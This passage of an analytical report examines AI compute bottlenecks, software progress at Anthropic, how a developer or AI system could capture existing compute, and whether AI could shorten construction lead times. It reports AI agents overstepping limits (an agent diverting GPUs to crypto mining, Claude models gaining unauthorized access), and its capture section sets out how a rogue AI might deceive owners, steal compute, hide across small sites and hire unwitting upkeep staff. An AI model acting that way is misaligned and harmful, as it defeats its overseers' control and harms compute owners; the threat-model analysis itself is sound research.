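| Unlimited | 2 times | 32 times | No limit at r = 0 |

When r is negative, L^r shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and the pace approaches a^(1/r). This limit is 2 if r is −1 and 32 if r is −0.2.

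Epoch AI has used this reasoning to argue that if compute and labor are complements (r below zero), a software-driven acceleration would last only until compute ran short. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this argument and calculates that r = −0.2 would cap research at about 30 times its current pace. At that pace, a developer would do a year's research in about 12 days, so it might still pull far ahead despite the cap.

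The ceiling also depends heavily on a, whose value nobody knows. With r at −0.2, unlimited labor would speed up progress by a factor of about 6 if a is 0.7 and about 410 if a is 0.3. A company that already has more ideas than it can test is closer to its ceiling than one that has spare chips and too few researchers.

Tasks that AI can't yet do create a similar ceiling. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity can't exceed

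L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is now human labor only, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times what the human researchers could do alone. At 99 percent it is 10,000 times. The last few tasks therefore matter a great deal.

Experiments also compete with other work for the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models as separate possible bottlenecks. A developer with fixed hardware can ease one bottleneck only by taking chips from another use or from its customers. If OpenAI still splits its compute about evenly between research and customers, as it did in 2025, cutting off every customer could at most double its research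 compute and would lose it the revenue that pays for the chips.

### What the companies' own spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labor can replace compute in AI research by looking at how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily replace one with the other should shift heavily toward whichever gets cheaper.

Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. From only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, they estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − r) in the research formula. There is a ceiling if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

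They tried two versions of the model and got opposite answers:

| What the model counts as the compute input | Estimated σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All compute used for research | 2.58 | Labor can easily replace compute |
| Experiments close to the size of the company's largest models | −0.10 | Extra labor achieves almost nothing without more experiments |

The economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but −0.10 is within the margin of error of zero.

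The two versions differ because the largest models keep growing. If a company's research compute and the compute its largest models need both grow tenfold, it can run no more full-size tests than before. Better algorithms don't change this, because they make the experiments and the largest models more efficient in the same proportion.

A lot therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small tests. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would use. AI that got better at making such predictions could loosen the limit without any new chips.

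The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption is especially damaging to the second version, because it makes the number of full-size experiments constant. Their headcounts lump researchers and sales staff together, and they filled in many wages from job postings and salary websites. The data also stop before AI agents did much of the research.

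Whitfill and Wu show that, if σ is below 1, a software intelligence explosion can happen only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. They consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have started an explosion without help from AI.

A software intelligence explosion could fail even without a strict ceiling on progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a model in which compute accounts for about two thirds of research progress and labor for one third. By its estimates, software and total research inputs have grown at nearly the same rate, which puts the returns parameter close to 1. But adding AI researchers to fixed hardware increases only the labor input, so the parameter falls to roughly 0.3. The post calls for direct tests, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and comparing how much they achieve.

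### Faster progress at Anthropic in 2026

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

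METR mainly used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many tests. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

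Unreleased models are an important part of this evidence because they don't fit the explanation that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that one could argue this from public models alone. The result surprised many people, including METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year.

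Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger increase in research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result in three steps:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Software progress depends on both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times.
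3. Improvements get harder to find, so after several months at the new pace the figure is perhaps ten times.

Anthropic employees informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. But people can misjudge their own productivity, and in April 2026 Greenblatt guessed the true figure was only about 1.55 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that making researchers four times as fast would speed up overall AI progress by only 1.75 times.

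If software used to improve about threefold a year, two to three times that pace would mean a 9-fold to 27-fold gain each year (3² to 3³). The tenfold gain in the first example would then be near the low end of what Anthropic is achieving. Readers can't confirm this from METR's public data, because Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress.

Anthropic was adding compute rapidly throughout the period METR assessed, so the assessment doesn't show what a developer can do on fixed hardware. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but training compute still grew, and experiments use compute too.

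Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labor and research compute both increase by the same factor, labor accounts for 55 percent of the resulting gain. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent makes AI responsible for about 44 percent of the acceleration. By the same formula, ten times as much labor with no new chips would make software progress 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both labor and research compute would make it ten times as fast.

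Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its research compute grew. If shortages of chips and data centers kept it from growing as fast as Tadepalli assumes, AI deserves more of the credit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how developers divide their compute. Several years of such figures could help settle the question.

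Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra warns that simply extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration feeds on itself. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a company that keeps adding chips may not hit the limits that a company with fixed hardware would.

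The full loop that Forethought describes had not begun by October 2026. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon. The results come from well-specified tasks, and progress on less clearly defined work may be slower. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the tests.

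The assessment is even less clear about whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. When METR included other developers' models, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The other developers may be speeding up less, but METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

### How long a software lead lasts

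A rival can copy better software without waiting for a turbine or a fab, which can stop a lead from compounding. Suppose A improves its software tenfold a year and B copies each improvement seven months later. B then improves at the same rate as A, so A's lead stays at about 3.8 to 1. If B couldn't copy and improved only threefold a year, A's lead would reach 37 to 1 after three years.

But if progress speeds up, B can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in effective compute widens. At threefold a year, being seven months behind means a gap of only 1.9 to 1, and the same delay would mean a larger gap at a faster rate.

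Open-weight models are the best public evidence of how long copying takes, though their developers also make their own advances. According to SemiAnalysis, they caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after its release. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after OpenAI released it.

The choice of test can change the direction of the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and puts DeepSeek V3 level with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a lag of 9.8 months. That was the widest gap it found, and by mid-2026 the gap had shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. But *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap in January 2025, one month after DeepSeek V3, so it isn't clear whether open models have been catching up since then.

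A lag of a few months can also mean a noticeable difference in ability. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in early 2026, which corresponds to 8 points on its index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as always catching up, because the best closed models keep gaining the ability to do new and more valuable tasks.

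All these comparisons start from the day a company releases a model. A leader that withholds its best model for six months has a longer lead than they show, and nobody can train on that model's answers in the meantime. Rivals can still learn from published research, hire the leader's employees or work out a method from hints about its results, but secrecy makes most of this harder. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's assessment removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently expects rivals to benefit from knowing how it works.

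AI could also speed up copying, since a follower can use AI systems to reconstruct the leader's methods. But the follower still has to train its own model, which can take months. If the leader's software doubled in efficiency every month, a follower seven months behind would have 1/128 of the leader's effective compute with the same number and type of chips.

A lead that large would last only while A kept finding improvements. Once A could get no more out of its existing chips, B could copy the methods it still lacked, and the gap would again depend mostly on how many chips each had. A would therefore have a strong reason to use its temporary lead to gain control of more hardware.

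## Could an AI system avoid the wait by taking over existing capacity?

Capture means gaining control of compute that someone else has already built, which avoids the wait for chips, power and buildings. A company can rent the machines, buy them or merge with their owner. A state can order the owner to give up capacity. An AI system acting on its own behalf might persuade or deceive the owner into giving it access, or steal computing time.

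### Renting

In early 2026 Anthropic needed compute sooner than anyone could build it. The company had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). On May 6 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site, from SpaceX. Anthropic expected more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month", according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. xAI had needed 10 to 15 months to build that much.

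Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

The two companies soon enlarged the deal, and SpaceX signed up other AI developers. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what each company told US regulators about the lease. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) gives Google's terms, and *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) gives those of the startup Reflection AI.

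| SpaceX customer | Monthly fee | How the lease can end |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms in June 2026 | $1.25 billion for about 325,000 GPUs | 90 days' notice by either side, after the first three months |
| Anthropic, terms in October 2026 | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers everything, expected in December | 90 days' notice by either side, from January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other |
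| Google | $920 million | 90 days' notice, from 2027 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | Runs through 2029 |

Renting existing capacity at short notice is expensive. Anthropic's June terms work out to about $3,850 per GPU per month, or $5.30 an hour, and Epoch AI suspects that the price includes a large premium. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its total compute bill (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). The company told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. It named short-term compute as the main reason for its $567 million operating loss that quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

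A tenant can also lose rented compute almost as fast as it got it. If SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would lose part of the capacity it rents from SpaceX by early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May. Some of the capacity meant to replace it would still be unfinished. Anthropic has $213.8 billion of contracts that a party can still cancel or that depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits. It expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027.

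Musk told Anthropic that SpaceX "might need [the compute] back" if compute became very scarce, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. He has also reserved the right to reclaim it if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The programmer Simon Willison presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm (Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). SpaceX would give up a lot of money by reclaiming the compute, because one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided more than a third of its revenue in the third quarter. But SpaceX has told regulators that it could easily find other tenants.

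Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To depend on them less, it has begun leasing dedicated data centers that other partners will build and manage.

Most of Anthropic's leases are for capacity that doesn't exist yet. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started. A tenant that leases an unbuilt data center avoids the cost of construction but still has to wait for it to be built. The Colossus 1 lease was quick because the site was already running and its owner was willing to move out.

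### Buying and merging

Buying a data center company gives more secure access to its capacity than renting from it, but takes longer. In October 2025, a group of investors that included Nvidia, Microsoft and xAI agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, which had about 5 GW of operating and planned capacity, for about $40 billion. The group expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2026. Even after such a purchase, most of the chips in the buildings belong to tenants, and the buyer has to honor their contracts.

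Sellers can refuse. In July 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific, a data center owner with about 1.3 GW of power, for about $9 billion in shares. Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down that October. Companies in large US mergers also generally have to notify the antitrust authorities and wait 30 days, and a full investigation can take a year.

SpaceX's acquisition of xAI in February 2026 (Morningstar, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*) is the best-known recent merger involving a leading AI developer. Musk already ran both companies, so the merger didn't take compute away from any rival.

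A developer probably couldn't buy most of the world's compute. The five hyperscalers that own most of it are worth trillions of dollars and want to lead in AI themselves.

### Orders from a government

A government can act faster than a buyer and doesn't need the owner's consent. The main US law for this, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before other orders. The president can also direct how companies allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. In January 2001 the government used the act to make gas suppliers keep selling to a California utility that was close to bankruptcy. The order redirected existing gas and took effect at once, but it lasted only a few weeks.

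The government could try to do the same with cloud computing, putting its own AI work at the front of the queue. The US has about three quarters of the world's AI compute, so a company with 11 percent of the world total would have almost seven times as much compute if it received everything in the country. No government is publicly known to have requisitioned AI compute on anything like this scale.

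The act requires the government to pay and to show a connection to national defense. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. The original act let the president requisition property outright, but that power lapsed in 1953.

Courts can reverse a seizure quickly. President Truman took over most of the US steel industry in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, and the owners got their mills back.

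Political pressure can work as fast as a court. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia chips, and carmakers began to run short of them. The Dutch suspended their order after about seven weeks.

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, but then declared the company a supply-chain risk instead. That dispute was about access to a model, but it suggests that a government may hesitate to test the act against an AI developer that can afford good lawyers. Courts and shareholders constrain China's government less, and a 2010 law lets it requisition civilian property for national defense, but China has far less compute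 within its borders than the United States does.

An AI system could benefit from a government order only if officials supported it. They might do so if the state regarded its developer as a national champion, or if they had come to rely on the system's advice.

### Persuasion, deception and theft

An AI system could get compute without tricking anyone if the owners expect to profit from providing it. Anthropic's suppliers already help finance its growth. Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, according to Forlini. An AI that made its developer's business more profitable could legally attract more hardware this way. Getting that hardware would take as long as an ordinary lease, and the owners could stop providing it whenever the returns disappointed them.

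Known cases of getting computing by deception are tiny by comparison. Over several months in 2021, a Nebraska man, Charles Parks, tricked two cloud companies out of more than $3.5 million of computing, which he used to mine cryptocurrency. He later went to prison. At the rate in Anthropic's June terms, $3.5 million pays for about two hours of the compute Anthropic rents from SpaceX.

Thieves have taken over far larger numbers of weak machines. By early 2018 the Smominru network had infected more than 526,000 Windows computers and was using them to mine cryptocurrency. If each had a thousandth of an H100's speed, the whole network would equal about 526 H100s. Security companies and police can dismantle such networks, although some recover after being disrupted.

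Chip smuggling into China is the largest known unlawful flow of AI compute. But the smugglers' customers paid for the chips and needed somewhere to install and power them.

AI systems have also begun to break into or misuse computers. Researchers linked to Alibaba reported that ROME, an AI agent they were training, diverted some of their GPUs to mining cryptocurrency without being told to. The company's security systems flagged the activity. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Neither company described an AI that gained lasting control of a large amount of compute.

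To survive on its own, an AI would need to combine several separate abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for some of these, including whether a model can copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of its developer's systems, install itself on other machines, and obtain money or compute.

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) found no decisive barrier to a population of rogue AI systems growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. METR thought they could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year from online fraud, and experts it consulted thought a competent group could keep most of its machines hidden from the authorities.

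That would be a serious danger, but it would give the AI far less compute than the large developers have. At the price Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in June, $500 million a year rents about 11,000 GPUs, a twentieth of the number in Colossus 1. METR estimated that gaming GPUs made up about 10 percent of the compute then available for running AI, so even if the AI could steal all of them, which is impossible, the large developers would still be well ahead. The estimate of millions of workers is possible because each copy of a finished model needs few chips to run. Training a better model takes many more.

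### How much is there to take?

Suppose a rival controls a share s of the world's compute. If it captured everything else, its share would rise from s to 1, so capture alone can multiply its compute by at most

1 ÷ s

A rival with 20 percent of existing capacity could grow fivefold by taking over the rest. A developer that doubles its compute every year would need about 2.3 years to grow that much (2^2.3 ≈ 5).

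| Starting share | Most that capture can add up to | Years to grow as much by doubling every year | Years at 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 20 times | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 11 percent | 9.1 times | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 percent | 5 times | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The second row roughly matches OpenAI's position at the end of 2025. Chinese companies together are near the first row, with just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A small rogue AI could in theory multiply its capacity many times over by taking over existing capacity, because its share is close to zero, but it has the least money and legal standing to do so.

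The ceiling understates how much capture shifts the balance between rivals, because the others lose what the captor gains. If a rival with 20 percent of all compute takes half of what everyone else holds, it ends up with 60 percent and the others with 40. Its own compute has tripled, but its ratio to the others' compute has risen sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5. To reach that ratio by building, it would have to expand its compute sixfold while everyone else added none.

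How much an AI system gains on its rivals by taking over capacity depends on who was using that capacity before. Suppose the system has 20 percent of all computing capacity, other AI developers have 20 percent, and the remaining 60 percent is used to select ads or serve ordinary cloud customers. If the system takes 40 percentage points from that last group, its capacity goes from equal to the other developers' to three times theirs. The developers lose nothing they were using, though they can no longer rent the capacity it took.

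AI companies are already lawfully acquiring some of this capacity, which leaves an AI system less room to grow by taking over the rest. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of world compute between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would then have about 80 percent within five years. Sustaining fourfold growth after that would require total AI investment to more than double every year.

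Gains from more efficient software multiply the gains from capturing compute. A rival that made its software ten times as efficient and quintupled its compute by capturing existing capacity would have 50 times its original effective compute, without anyone building new capacity.

### Putting captured compute to work

SpaceX's experience with Colossus 1 shows how hard captured compute can be to use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away and ran into delays in the links between them. An aging network and a mix of Nvidia chip generations made the problem worse. Musk has given a simpler reason for leasing the site to Anthropic, saying that xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Both accounts may be true. But SpaceX owned all of these sites, and an AI system that had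 just seized data centers from many different owners would probably have more trouble.

Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, so distance between them causes delays. A signal takes about 0.08 milliseconds to travel 10 miles through optical fiber, many times longer than it takes to cross a building. Mixing fast and slow chips causes a similar delay because the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones at every step.

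Neither problem matters much for running finished models, because separate copies can work on separate tasks and barely need to communicate. Colossus 1's mixed chips made it poorly suited to training xAI's Grok models but suitable for running Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. An AI system that took over data centers could therefore run millions of AI researchers across scattered sites and keep its best site for training.

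Some training can also work over slow links. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers trained small models on eight separate groups of machines that communicated 500 times less than usual, and the models performed just as well. A year later the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. That run used roughly 8,000 times less computation than the largest known training run, so it is weak evidence about training the largest models this way.

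Software can also hide the differences between chips. Anthropic has a system that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but the company says this took "years of significant investment to build". A rival that already had such a system could put captured chips to use much faster than one that didn't. AI programmers might build one in less time.

If an AI system took over a data center, the owner could notice and cut the power. Large AI sites would be especially hard to take over, since their owners depend on them for billions of dollars of revenue and would see at once that the machines had stopped doing their usual work. The system could instead spread itself over many small sites, but it would get less compute from each and have more trouble combining them.

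A tenant with a valid contract doesn't face this problem until the owner gives notice. If a developer's software doubled in efficiency every month, as in the fastest cases of a software intelligence explosion, it would become eight times as efficient during a 90-day notice period, and the developer might then be able to outbid everyone for new leases. At today's pace of progress, however, losing a large part of its compute after 90 days would set the developer back.

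Captured machines also need people to maintain them. When Meta trained Llama 3 on a cluster of 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the GPUs and their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, if every fault had ruined one GPU, the cluster would have lost about 9 percent of its GPUs in a year. So a site without technicians could keep most of its chips for a long time, but only if the pumps, cooling units and power supply also kept working, since a single burst pipe or failed transformer could stop a whole building.

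An AI could pay people to do the upkeep, and they wouldn't need to know whom they were working for. But it would then depend on those people continuing to show up, and on power companies and parts suppliers that a government can order to stop serving it. As long as it depends on them, an AI that seizes compute against the will of a functioning state is in a weak position, and it would do better to keep the cooperation of the people who already run the data centers.

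### When capacity takes years to replace

Long lead times make existing capacity more valuable to take or destroy, since its owner can't quickly replace it.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have 100 units of compute and both double every year. B destroys half of A's chips. If A's existing orders still arrive, A has 750 units after three years and B has 800, so the attack makes little difference. If B instead blocks all of A's deliveries for three years, A still has 100 units and B is ahead by 8 to 1. When capacity grows this fast, the supply of new chips is a better target than the chips A already has. If A could get replacement deliveries within three months, B would gain little from either attack.

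Large transformers are a weak point because replacements take so long to arrive. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 of them at the Metcalf substation in California. The utility rerouted power and repaired the substation in 27 days, so the attack did far less harm than the normal replacement time would suggest. Spare parts can also limit the harm from more sophisticated sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm probably wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. Replacing EUV machines or a burned-out fab that quickly would be much harder.

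Data centers have already become military targets. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, base a theory of deterrence on this vulnerability. They argue that if a great power saw a rival approaching AI that could dominate it, it would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by attacking power plants or the data centers themselves. Since every state knows this, each has a reason not to seek dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

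They want states to make the threat more stable, for example by agreeing on which steps would provoke which response and by building large data centers far from cities. They also want the US to make more of its own advanced chips, because an attack on Taiwan would cut off the chip supply of nearly every leading American developer. China would suffer too, but it might lose less because its AI companies already get much of their hardware from other sources.

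Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, criticized MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack a country that hasn't attacked anyone, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. They doubted that such a threat would keep the peace, or that a state could rely on its sabotage to work.

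Jason Ross Arnold raised a different problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). To deter a rival, a state has to know when that rival is getting close to superintelligence. A state that watches data centers and chip purchases can miss a breakthrough in software, or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and attack it needlessly. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered that year, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that deterrence doesn't require perfect information and that the alternatives are worse.

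Lead times strengthen the case for MAIM when a rival needs new gigawatt sites, because it has to leave them exposed to attack for a year or more before they are useful and can't rebuild them quickly. Arnold's objection is much stronger when a rival gets its advantage from better software on rented chips. Those chips may sit in a dozen data centers that also serve hospitals and banks, and a foreign government might learn about the lease only when the company renting them out reports it to investors.

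## Could advanced AI shorten the lead times themselves?

Today's lead times depend on how fast engineers, officials and construction crews work. If AI could do much of their work, the rival with the best AI might also spend the least time waiting for hardware. How much time AI would save depends on what causes each delay.

| Kind of delay | Example | What AI could do soon | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
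| Paperwork | Grid studies, environmental reviews | Run calculations and write drafts in days | Official decisions, hearings and lawsuits |
| Design | Transformers, chip layouts | Turn weeks of work into days | Tests of the finished design |
| Coordination | Crews waiting for parts or for each other | Improve schedules and warn of problems | Late deliveries |
| Labor | Electricians, transformer winders | Train and guide workers | The work itself, until robots can do it |
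| Manufacture | Turbines, EUV machines | Get more out of existing lines | Building new lines |
| Physical processes | Wafers in a fab, paper drying in a transformer | Very little | Nearly all of the wait |

### What software has sped up so far

The largest measured time saving is in grid studies. In 2025 David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, wrote to all six regional grid operators that FERC regulates about software that automates these studies. One such program, SUGAR, simulates the flow of power to find lines that a new plant would overload. A study of a large group of power plants had taken nearly two years by hand, and SUGAR redid it in 10 days with largely similar results. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, told a meeting of the energy group ESIG that SUGAR found more than 99 percent of the problems that MISO's older software had found.

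But MISO's studies of its 2022 and 2023 groups of projects fell behind schedule again while it was using the new process, according to RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)*. SUGAR speeds up the early phases of a study, but the operator still has to check the results and give developers time to decide whether to proceed. Construction takes much longer than either. Large regional power lines typically take 6 to 10 years to enter service, according to MISO's *Answer of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, Inc* (2026).

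PJM is using an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project to review applications. Tapestry earlier helped Chile's grid operator cut some planning tasks from several days to a few hours, according to Utility Dive. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) says the operator will evaluate the tool during its current round of studies, which should take one to two years. Faster reviews won't help the 51 GW of PJM projects that already have signed agreements. Developers aren't building many of these, and state permits and equipment shortages are slowing others.

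AI can also write permit documents quickly. The US Department of Energy reported that an AI tool from the company Everstar produced a 208-page reactor licensing document in one day, work that usually takes a team four to six weeks. The test covered one chapter of an application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). Licensing NuScale's small reactor took seven years and $500 million, according to Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*. Saving six weeks would have shortened that process by less than 2 percent. AI would have to help with the rest of the process too, much of which is regulators asking questions and applicants answering them. A presidential order now calls for a licensing decision within 18 months.

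AI could speed up some parts of environmental reviews, but not others. The median US environmental impact statement took 2.2 years in 2024, according to TechInformed. PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, found that AI agents can draft sections of these statements with promising results but still need human oversight. Agencies also have to consider public comments, and surveys of migrating birds have to wait for the birds to arrive.

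Google researchers reported in 2021 that an AI system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that can take engineers months. Google has used the system for several generations of its TPUs, but other researchers who tested the method found that older software could match or beat it. Even a chip designed instantly would have to be made in a fab, where an advanced wafer spends roughly 80 to 120 days.

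The consultancy magazine ThinkSet describes data center builders using AI to compare finished work with the plan and to search contracts and daily reports. This can reveal that one crew is about to delay another, but the crews still have to do the work.

### Why the slowest part matters most

Suppose a project takes 36 months: 12 for permits and design, then 24 for construction. AI cuts the first part to one month and the second by a quarter. The project now takes

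1 + 18 = 19 months

Permits and design became 12 times as fast, but the whole project became only 1.9 times as fast. Eliminating the remaining month of permits and design would save only that month, while halving the remaining construction time would save nine. The part of a job that speeds up least comes to account for most of the time, a pattern computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

Waiting for equipment can cancel much of the time saved. If the project also needs a large power transformer, and the developer orders it on the first day, the average wait of 128 weeks means the project can't open for almost 30 months. That wait caused no delay when the project took 36 months, but now it determines the opening date, so the developer saves about six months instead of 17.

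A developer could use AI to get around the wait for a transformer, for example by redesigning the site to suit one from another buyer's canceled order. But to shorten the wait for everyone, AI would have to help factories make more transformers.

### Factories that build more factories

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI could eventually do this across the whole economy. They expect three stages:

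1. AI directs human workers. Many of these workers would come from office jobs that AI had taken over, and AI would give each of them expert instructions. Hadshar and Davidson think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories. With current physical technology, this system could double in size about once a year.
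3. Very small machines build things almost atom by atom. These might eventually copy themselves within days or weeks.

Growth speeds up in their account partly because manufacturers learn from experience. In many industries, costs fall by a fairly steady percentage each time total past production doubles. If the robot economy's first doubling took 12 months and each later one took 20 percent less time than the one before, the next three would take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. The first ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase, would take about four and a half years, compared with ten years if each took 12 months.

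Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also argues that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason is that a robot factory can double output by building an identical factory, whereas an AI running on a fixed set of chips has to keep finding better methods.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) tests the one-year figure with US government tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast these industries could grow if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made. If factories ran as they do today and labor were free, output would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year, doubling in 1.1 years. Including the cost of the robots and computers that replace the workers lowers the rate only to 0.56.

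In this calculation, a $30,000 robot that replaces labor worth $30 an hour and works nearly around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks.

Binder also calculates how construction delays affect the growth rate. A builder spends money throughout a project, so the average dollar sits idle for about half the construction time. The doubling times below follow from Binder's rates for factories that run day and night, with about five weeks to deliver and install equipment.

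| Construction time | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 11 months |
| 1 year | 0.66 | 13 months |
| 2 years | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 4 years | 0.48 | 17 months |

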